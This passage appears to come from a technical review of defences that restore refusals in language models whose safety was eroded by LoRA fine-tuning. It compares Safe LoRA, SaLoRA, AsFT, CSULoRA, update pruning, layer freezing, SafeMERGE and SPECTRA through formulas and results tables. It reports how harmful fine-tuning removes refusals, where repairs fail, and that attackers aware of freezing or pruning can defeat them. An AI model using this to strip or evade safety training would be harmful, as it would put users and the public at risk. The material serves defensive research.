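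This subspace has a much weaker link to refusal than r does, because V isn't selected for its effect on refusal and also includes the changes that teach a model to follow instructions and use a chat format. For a query matrix, V's outputs lie inside an attention head, so a researcher can't compare them with r by cosine similarity. If post-training changed every weight a little, V can probably produce outputs in every direction, in which case the subspace is the whole space. The sizes of V's singular values then show only which directions changed most.

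Marchenko Breneur and colleagues use such a subspace in their method but say it is only a proxy that may be noisy, incomplete or mixed up with unrelated learning. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues found that safety has no separable subspace in the weights, which is another reason for caution.

### Safe LoRA

Several later methods build on *Safe LoRA*, which appeared in 2024. It edits a trained adapter as follows:

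1. For each adapted matrix, compute V.
2. Build from V a matrix C that favours the outputs V can produce.
3. Multiply the adapter's update by C to get CΔW.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between ΔW and CΔW, treating each matrix as one long vector.
5. If the cosine is below a threshold τ, replace ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise, leave it unchanged.

The method assumes that an update is dangerous when it points away from the change that post-training made to the weights. It needs the base model's weights but no training data or further training.

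The exact projection onto V's outputs is V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. Computing it took about two seconds per matrix, so Safe LoRA uses a version that is some 250 times faster:

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. This is not a true projection. Suppose V has 0.4 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so ‖V‖ is about 0.41. C then has 0.39 and 0.02 on its diagonal, and an update that adds (1, 1) to the output becomes (0.39, 0.02). The update has turned towards the direction that post-training changed most, but it has also lost 73% of its length. The exact projection would leave (1, 1) as it was, because this V can produce any output in the plane.

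In the study's tests, the exact version did repair an adapter trained on harmful examples, so V can't have behaved as a full-rank matrix there. It may have been nearly rank-deficient, or the matrix inversion may have been inaccurate.

The study trained rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices of Llama-2-7B-Chat, 64 matrices in all. Attack success, the share of harmful prompts whose answers contain no refusal phrase, was 3.0% in the original model.

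| Training data | Updates replaced | Attack success, before and after repair | Task score, before and after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | all | 95.8% → 3.0% | 4.54 → 6.34 |
| 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | 7 of 64 | 45.5% → 8.8% | 50.7% → 49.8% |
| Dialogue summaries only | 7 of 64 | 9.7% → 3.9% | 49.6% → 51.0% |
| Alpaca | not stated | 86.7% → 6.7% | 5.06 → 5.62 |

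The task score is a rating out of 10 for general answers in the first and last rows, and the overlap with reference summaries in the other two.

The first row is weak evidence for the repair. The original model scored 6.31 on general answers, so both numbers after the repair were almost exactly what they would be with the adapter switched off. The second row is stronger evidence because the original model scored only 34% on summaries, which means the repaired adapter kept nearly all of its new skill while losing most of its harmful effect.

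The Alpaca row probably overstates the damage. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers at an average of only 2.25 out of 5 before the repair, so many of the answers without a refusal phrase can't have been very harmful.

Llama-3-8B was harder to repair. Safe LoRA had to replace about 35% of the updates, and attack success after training on summaries and harmful examples fell only from 20.6% to 10.3%.

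### SaLoRA, AsFT and CSULoRA

Later methods changed when the correction happens, or how abruptly.

| Method | When it acts | What it needs | What it does to the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | after training | base model | replaces it in selected matrices |
| SaLoRA | during training | safety prompts | keeps its output away from safety features |
| AsFT | during training | base model | penalises the part outside the alignment subspace |
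| CSULoRA | after training | base model | shrinks the parts outside the subspace |

*SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) uses safety data to compute a fixed module and places it in the adapter before training. It also chooses the adapter's starting values to suit the task. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, describe the module as a projection onto the space perpendicular to the model's original safety features. If the only safety feature were (1, 0), an adapter output of (−2, 3) would become (0, 3). SaLoRA is closer to the refusal direction than Safe LoRA is, because it starts from how the model processes particular prompts. But it can only block what the adapter itself writes along the safety features. The frozen matrices in later layers still receive altered inputs, and the resulting changes in their outputs can also weaken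 refusal.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, add a penalty to the training loss:

loss = task loss + λ‖(I − C)ΔW‖²

Here C is the exact projection onto V's outputs, so (I − C)ΔW is the part of the update outside the alignment subspace. The penalty resembles ProCon's but applies to the weights instead of hidden states.

The researchers justify it with the idea of a "narrow safety basin". In three models, they could move the weights 13 to 67 times as far along the alignment direction as along the direction of a harmful fine-tune before the model became unsafe. The difference is unsurprising, because moving the weights towards those of a harmful model is bound to make the model harmful. A comparison with benign fine-tunes would be more informative.

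They also found that harmful updates were almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, with an average cosine of 0.0006. Less than a millionth of the update's squared length therefore lies along that direction, so a penalty on everything perpendicular to it would apply to almost the whole update. The formula is applied to each matrix separately, and the share of the update inside the subspace could be much larger there, but the cosines don't show how large.

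As a control, Yang and colleagues penalised the part along the alignment direction instead, and harmful answers stayed common. But if that part is tiny, penalising it barely restrains training, and the control is not a fair comparison.

AsFT performed well when Llama-2-7B was fine-tuned on four tasks with 10% harmful examples mixed in. Across these tasks, the model gave harmful answers to 35.5% of malicious instructions after ordinary training, 14.5% after Safe LoRA and 6.9% with AsFT. Average task accuracy was 63.1%, 62.2% and 65.6%, respectively. For training without harmful examples, the study reports results only for news classification, where the harmful answer rate was 2.4% after ordinary training, which left little to repair.

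CSULoRA, the method of Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, splits the update to each matrix into four parts, according to whether its inputs lie inside or outside the directions V responds to and whether its outputs lie inside or outside the directions V produces. The method counts only enough directions as "inside" to account for 95% of V's squared size, which avoids the problem of a subspace that contains everything.

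The part inside on both sides stays unchanged. Each of the other three is multiplied by

1 / (1 + λ), with λ = E / (E_both + 0.05 E_total)

where E is the sum of that part's squared entries. Suppose the part inside on both sides has E = 4, each mixed part has 2, and the part outside on both sides has 12. The denominator is 4 + 0.05 × 20 = 5, so λ is 0.4 for the mixed parts and 2.4 for the last one. CSULoRA then keeps 71% of each mixed part and 29% of the outside part. It never removes a part completely, since λ can't exceed 20. A final step compresses the result back to the adapter's original rank.

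### How the repairs compare

Two studies compared several of these methods. Bach and colleagues trained rank-32 adapters on Dolly, a benign dataset. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues trained on 20,000 instruction-following examples, 5% of them unsafe. They included unsafe examples because they found that benign data damaged safety inconsistently. For the first three models, the table gives harmful response rates according to Llama Guard 3 and human review. For the last two, it gives attack success measured by phrase matching.

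| Model | Aligned | Ordinary LoRA | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA | CSULoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, Dolly | 0% | 21.4% | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| Llama-3.1 8B, Dolly | 1.4% | 25.5% | 11.0% | 8.1% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Dolly | 0% | 24.7% | not tested | 3.4% | not tested |
| Llama-3.2 3B, 5% unsafe | 2.7% | 60.6% | 62.1% | 40.6% | 1.7% |
| Gemma-3 4B, 5% unsafe | 2.5% | 48.9% | 4.0% | 54.6% | 1.4% |

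Safe LoRA and SaLoRA helped in every test on Dolly, but with unsafe data each failed on at least one model. SaLoRA's results on Dolly may also be somewhat inflated, because its safety prompts and the test prompts both came from AdvBench.

CSULoRA worked on both models. It kept all of the gain in instruction following in Gemma-3 4B and about 60% of it in Llama-3.2 3B. These figures come from one training run per model, with no measure of over-refusal.

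The repairs on Dolly mostly restored refusals of plain requests. Bach and colleagues tested Llama-3.1 with an attack on the opening of its answers. The attack succeeded 47% of the time on the aligned model, 78% after ordinary LoRA, 73% after Safe LoRA and 69% after SaLoRA.

Their own method trains the model further after fine-tuning to make harmful text less probable. It uses the curvature of the task loss, meaning how sharply the loss rises as the weights move in each direction, to find changes that raise the loss only slightly. This lowered the harmful response rate to 3.0% in Llama-3.1 and 1.5% in Qwen2.5, though the attack still succeeded 63% of the time on Llama-3.1.

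Bach and colleagues argue that such small changes are enough because fine-tuning leaves the model's safety structure in place. Across harmful texts, the losses before and after LoRA training had a correlation of 0.99, compared with −0.47 to 0.86 for code, medical and reading questions. But the correlation stayed at 0.99 even though the model started answering a quarter of harmful requests, so it evidently doesn't measure refusal.

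### Why a projection needs a shrinkage control

Suppose a developer multiplies the whole update by a number c. At c = 1 the model is the fine-tuned one, and at c = 0 it is the aligned model, with all its refusals back. Any repair that makes the update much smaller should therefore restore some refusal, whichever directions it removes. In the example above, C cut an update to 27% of its length, so the fair comparison is with the original update multiplied by 0.27.

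Lee and colleagues ran this comparison on Llama-3.1-8B after training it on 100 harmful examples. They used a Safe LoRA-style projection with a different scaling of C. For comparison, they shrank each matrix's original update to its length after projection, and they also projected onto random subspaces of the same dimension. The table gives refusal rates over three seeds for two ordinary training runs, one with adapters on the attention and MLP matrices and the other on attention only. The original model refused 92% to 96% of these prompts.

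| Repair | Length left | Attention and MLP, five epochs | Attention only, three epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Projection where the cosine is below 0.5 | 28–79% | 0–4% | 0% |
| Projection where the cosine is below 0.7 | 17–31% | 52–80% | 6–12% |
| Projection of every matrix | 8–17% | 88–96% | 80–94% |
| Shrinking to the same length | 8–17% | 48–78% | 28–70% |
| Random subspace | 42–46% | 2–36% | 2–22% |

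The projection beat plain shrinkage in both cases, so the subspace estimated from V contains something relevant to refusal. But shrinkage alone restored a large part of the refusals. If the projection had been compared only with the unrepaired model, all of the recovery would have seemed to come from the subspace. The random subspaces are a weaker control because they left much more of the update in place.

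These results cover only refusal. When as little as 8% of the update's length is left, the model may also have lost much of what it learned from fine-tuning. A full comparison would measure how much task skill each repair keeps at the same refusal rate.

Safe LoRA may have failed on Llama-3.2 3B because Marchenko Breneur and colleagues used the default threshold of 0.5. At that threshold, the similar projection in the table also restored almost no refusal. The scaling of C can't explain the failure at this step because it doesn't affect a cosine. Replacing more of the updates might have worked, but with some loss of task performance.

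### Removing the largest parts of the update

A repair can also be done without V, using only the update. Lee and colleagues used singular value decomposition to split each update into components, then deleted the two with the largest singular values.

This worked well at first. They trained four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 5 to 100 harmful examples, with adapters on the attention matrices only and three passes through the data. Wherever training had removed refusals, deleting the top two parts of the update brought the refusal rate back to between 76% and 100%. Deleting two random directions never raised it above 26%, but this also removes less of the update, which could explain part of the difference.

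The repair carried over to other prompts and did not cause over-refusal. These are averages over 12 runs on three models:

| | AdvBench refusal | HarmBench refusal | StrongREJECT refusal | Over-refusal on *XSTest* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.5% | 88.2% | 93.8% | 3.5% |
| After harmful training | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Top two parts removed | 94.0% | 81.3% | 81.8% | 0.8% |

It depended on short training, however. With adapters on the MLP matrices as well, and 100 harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B gave these results:

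| Passes through the data | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of the update | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Share of squared length in the top two parts | 50% | 55% | 59% | 60% | 61% |
| Refusal after removing them | 85% | 79% | 71% | 41% | 34% |

The top two parts held a growing share of the update, but removing them did not work better with longer training, apparently because the update itself was also growing. After eight passes, the part left behind had a length of about √0.395 × 0.70 = 0.44, more than twice the length of the whole update after one pass. This remainder seems to have been enough to suppress most refusals by itself.

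Deleting more parts can help. When Lee and colleagues mixed harmful examples with ordinary ones, deleting the top four parts restored refusal to at least 98% in all nine runs. But the number of parts they needed to delete varied with the share of harmful data, and they couldn't tell that number from the singular values. A warning score computed from those values flagged only 3 of 14 failed repairs, and ten of the 11 it missed came from ordinary training.

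The effect on task performance is also hard to judge. When just enough parts were deleted to restore refusal, the adapters kept 98% of their gain in predicting reference answers but only 28% of their gain in word overlap with those answers.

### Freezing layers during training

Another approach limits which weights the update can touch in the first place. If refusal depends on certain layers, a company that offers fine-tuning could freeze them. Activation patching had located the damage from harmful training in Llama-3.1-8B at about the middle of the network, so Lee and colleagues froze the lower 18 of its 32 layers and repeated the training. As a control, they froze the upper 18 instead. The table gives refusal rates over three seeds:

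| Training examples | Nothing frozen | Lower 18 frozen | Upper 18 frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
| 100 harmful | 0% | 0–1% | 0% |
| 5 harmful, 95 ordinary | 0–10% | 74–92% | 2–6% |
| 15 harmful, 85 ordinary | 0–2% | 8–14% | 0–2% |
| 35 harmful, 65 ordinary | 0–2% | 0–4% | 0–2% |

When training used five harmful examples, freezing the lower layers kept refusal near its original rate, and the effect depended on which layers were frozen. The protection held with ten examples but collapsed with 25. With 100, training removed refusals through the upper layers alone, as the patching results in an earlier section showed.

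Freezing part of the model can therefore help a customer whose data accidentally contain a few harmful examples. When 5% of the data were harmful, the partly frozen model still learned most of the ordinary task.

Freezing had different effects in other models. With 25 harmful examples, it kept refusal at 95% to 98% in OLMo-2-7B, but only at 33% to 60% in Qwen2.5-14B and 21% to 52% in Tulu 3, a Llama-based model. In Yi-1.5-9B, freezing the other end of the network worked almost as well, so the choice of layers can't explain the benefit.

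Attackers who know about layer freezing or the removal of the top two parts can defeat both.

### Merging with a safer model

*SafeMERGE* (2025) merges the fine-tuned model with a safety-aligned one, but only in the layers whose updates depart most from safe behavior. In models fine-tuned on school maths problems and on questions about medical research, it merged 28 LoRA layers in Llama-2, 29 in Llama-3.1 and 34 in two Qwen models. Safe LoRA came second to SafeMERGE on task performance but ranked behind the other methods on safety.

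After the maths training, the merged Llama-3.1 solved 78.5% of the problems, more than the fine-tuned model, and gave fewer harmful answers than the original chat model. Merging therefore added safety behavior that the original didn't have, which can also make the model refuse more harmless requests.

### SPECTRA: writing the refusal direction into the weights

The methods so far use a refusal direction only indirectly or not at all. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* introduced SPECTRA, which writes the direction into the weights of one layer. It changes that layer's attention output matrix and MLP down-projection matrix, whose outputs are added to the residual stream.

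1. Run harmful prompts through the fine-tuned model and collect the inputs X that reach the matrix W while the model answers.
2. Compute the outputs WX and find the directions along which they are largest. Let P be the projection onto these directions.
3. Extract the refusal direction r from the aligned model.
4. Replace W with

W′ = W + a r rᵀPW

where the number a sets the strength of the change.

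The effect on any input x follows in one line. The old output is h = Wx, so the new one is

W′x = Wx + a r (rᵀPWx) = h + βr, with β = a rᵀPh

SPECTRA therefore works like activation addition, except that the amount of r it adds depends on the input. It needs no extra computation when the model runs, because the change is already in the weights.

Suppose r is (0.6, 0.8), P keeps only the first coordinate, and a is 0.1. A harmful request produces the output (5, 1). P turns it into (5, 0), whose dot product with r is 3, so SPECTRA adds 0.3r. A harmless request produces (0, 4), which P turns into (0, 0), so SPECTRA adds nothing. Without P, it would add 0.38r for the harmful request and 0.32r for the harmless one.

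Adding this matrix is the same as merging a rank-one adapter with write vector r and read vector aWᵀPr, except that the adapter is computed directly instead of trained. Since rᵀPh is the dot product of h with the single vector Pr, an output h can lie entirely within the "harmful" directions and still get no push towards refusal if that dot product is zero. If it is negative, SPECTRA pushes the model away from refusal.

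The proof also doesn't guarantee that β is small for harmless requests. That depends on P, which kept more than half of the directions in the Llama-2 models (2,096 or 3,096 of 4,096).

### Which refusal direction to use

After fine-tuning, a developer can reuse the aligned model's refusal direction, r₁, or extract a new one, r₂, from the fine-tuned model. The study compared the two in a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on medical data. The selection procedure chose r₁ from layer 14 at the template's last token, and r₂ from layer 13, four tokens earlier.

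The researchers left out P for this test and measured how often an automated attack succeeded. Without any repair, it succeeded 31% of the time. Adding r₂ at layer 13 lowered this only to 25%, while adding r₁ there lowered it to 4%. Adding r₁ at layer 14 lowered it to 20%. On another attack that was already weak, adding r₁ at layer 13 slightly raised the success rate, from 1.4% to 2.8%.

The direction r₁ seems to work better than r₂ because the change was more selective with r₁. At the template's last token, where the answer begins, the size of β was much larger for harmful than for harmless requests with r₁, but only slightly larger with r₂. At the earlier token where the procedure had found r₂, neither direction was selective. Damage to r₂ doesn't explain the difference, because fine-tuning had weakened both directions. Harmful and harmless requests were less separated along both after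 fine-tuning, and the layer's attention and MLP modules wrote about a quarter less along each. The selectivity explanation rests on a single fine-tuned model.

To explain the missing quarter, the study split the change in the layer's output into a part from changes to the layer's own weights and a part from changes to its inputs, much as in the earlier derivation for adapters. Almost all of the loss came from the inputs. Layer 13 could still write refusal about as well as before, but the inputs it received from earlier layers now led it to write less.

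SPECTRA therefore compensates for damage elsewhere in the network instead of reversing it. It can only amplify what remains of a harmful request's component along Pr, so it does not help when that component is entirely gone.

### Results in five public models

The study applied SPECTRA to five publicly available models, all fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B-Chat or Gemma-2-9B. It doesn't say whether any of them used adapters, so the results may not carry over to LoRA. The other repairs in this section were all tested on LoRA adapters. The table gives attack success rates without and with SPECTRA:

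| Model | Plain harmful prompts | Automated attack | Harmful prompts from the model's own field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, medicine | 0% → 0% | 31% → 6% | 28.8% → 11.6% |
| Llama-2, law | 0% → 0% | 66% → 43% | 17.0% → 6.5% |
| Llama-2, finance | 0% → 0% | 62% → 47% | 8.5% → 7.1% |
| Gemma-2, medicine | 1% → 0% | 36% → 0% | 20.0% → 5.4% |
| Gemma-2, finance | 21% → 0% | 66% → 1% | 71.8% → 7.0% |

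The Gemma-2 finance model improved most. It was also the only one that answered more than 1% of the plain harmful prompts before the repair, so the evidence that SPECTRA restores ordinary refusals comes mainly from this model. In the other models, SPECTRA mostly made attacks harder and reduced harmful answers about the model's own field. The study reports no attack success rates for the original chat models, so it isn't clear how much of the models' weakness came from fine-tuning.

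The Llama-2 finance model hardly changed on several tests. Two further attacks succeeded as often as before (29.0% and 7.8%), and the results on finance prompts differed by two answers out of 142. A third attack's success rate fell from 28% to zero, but on the Gemma-2 finance model it rose from 8% to 10%.

SPECTRA raised refusals of ordinary Alpaca instructions by 0.2 percentage points on average, and by 1.3 points in the Gemma-2 finance model. In the same comparison, SafeMERGE raised them by 15.0 points and ordinary activation addition by 94.0. For these results, the researchers tuned SPECTRA's a and P separately for each model. Alpaca instructions also rarely resemble harmful requests. The study didn't test harmless prompts that do, such as those in *XSTest*, which a stronger refusal signal would be most likely to make a model refuse by mistake.

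Most scores on general and specialist benchmarks rose or fell by no more than two or three points. The largest drop was again in the Gemma-2 finance model, whose accuracy on a set of yes-or-no reading questions fell from 91% to 86%.
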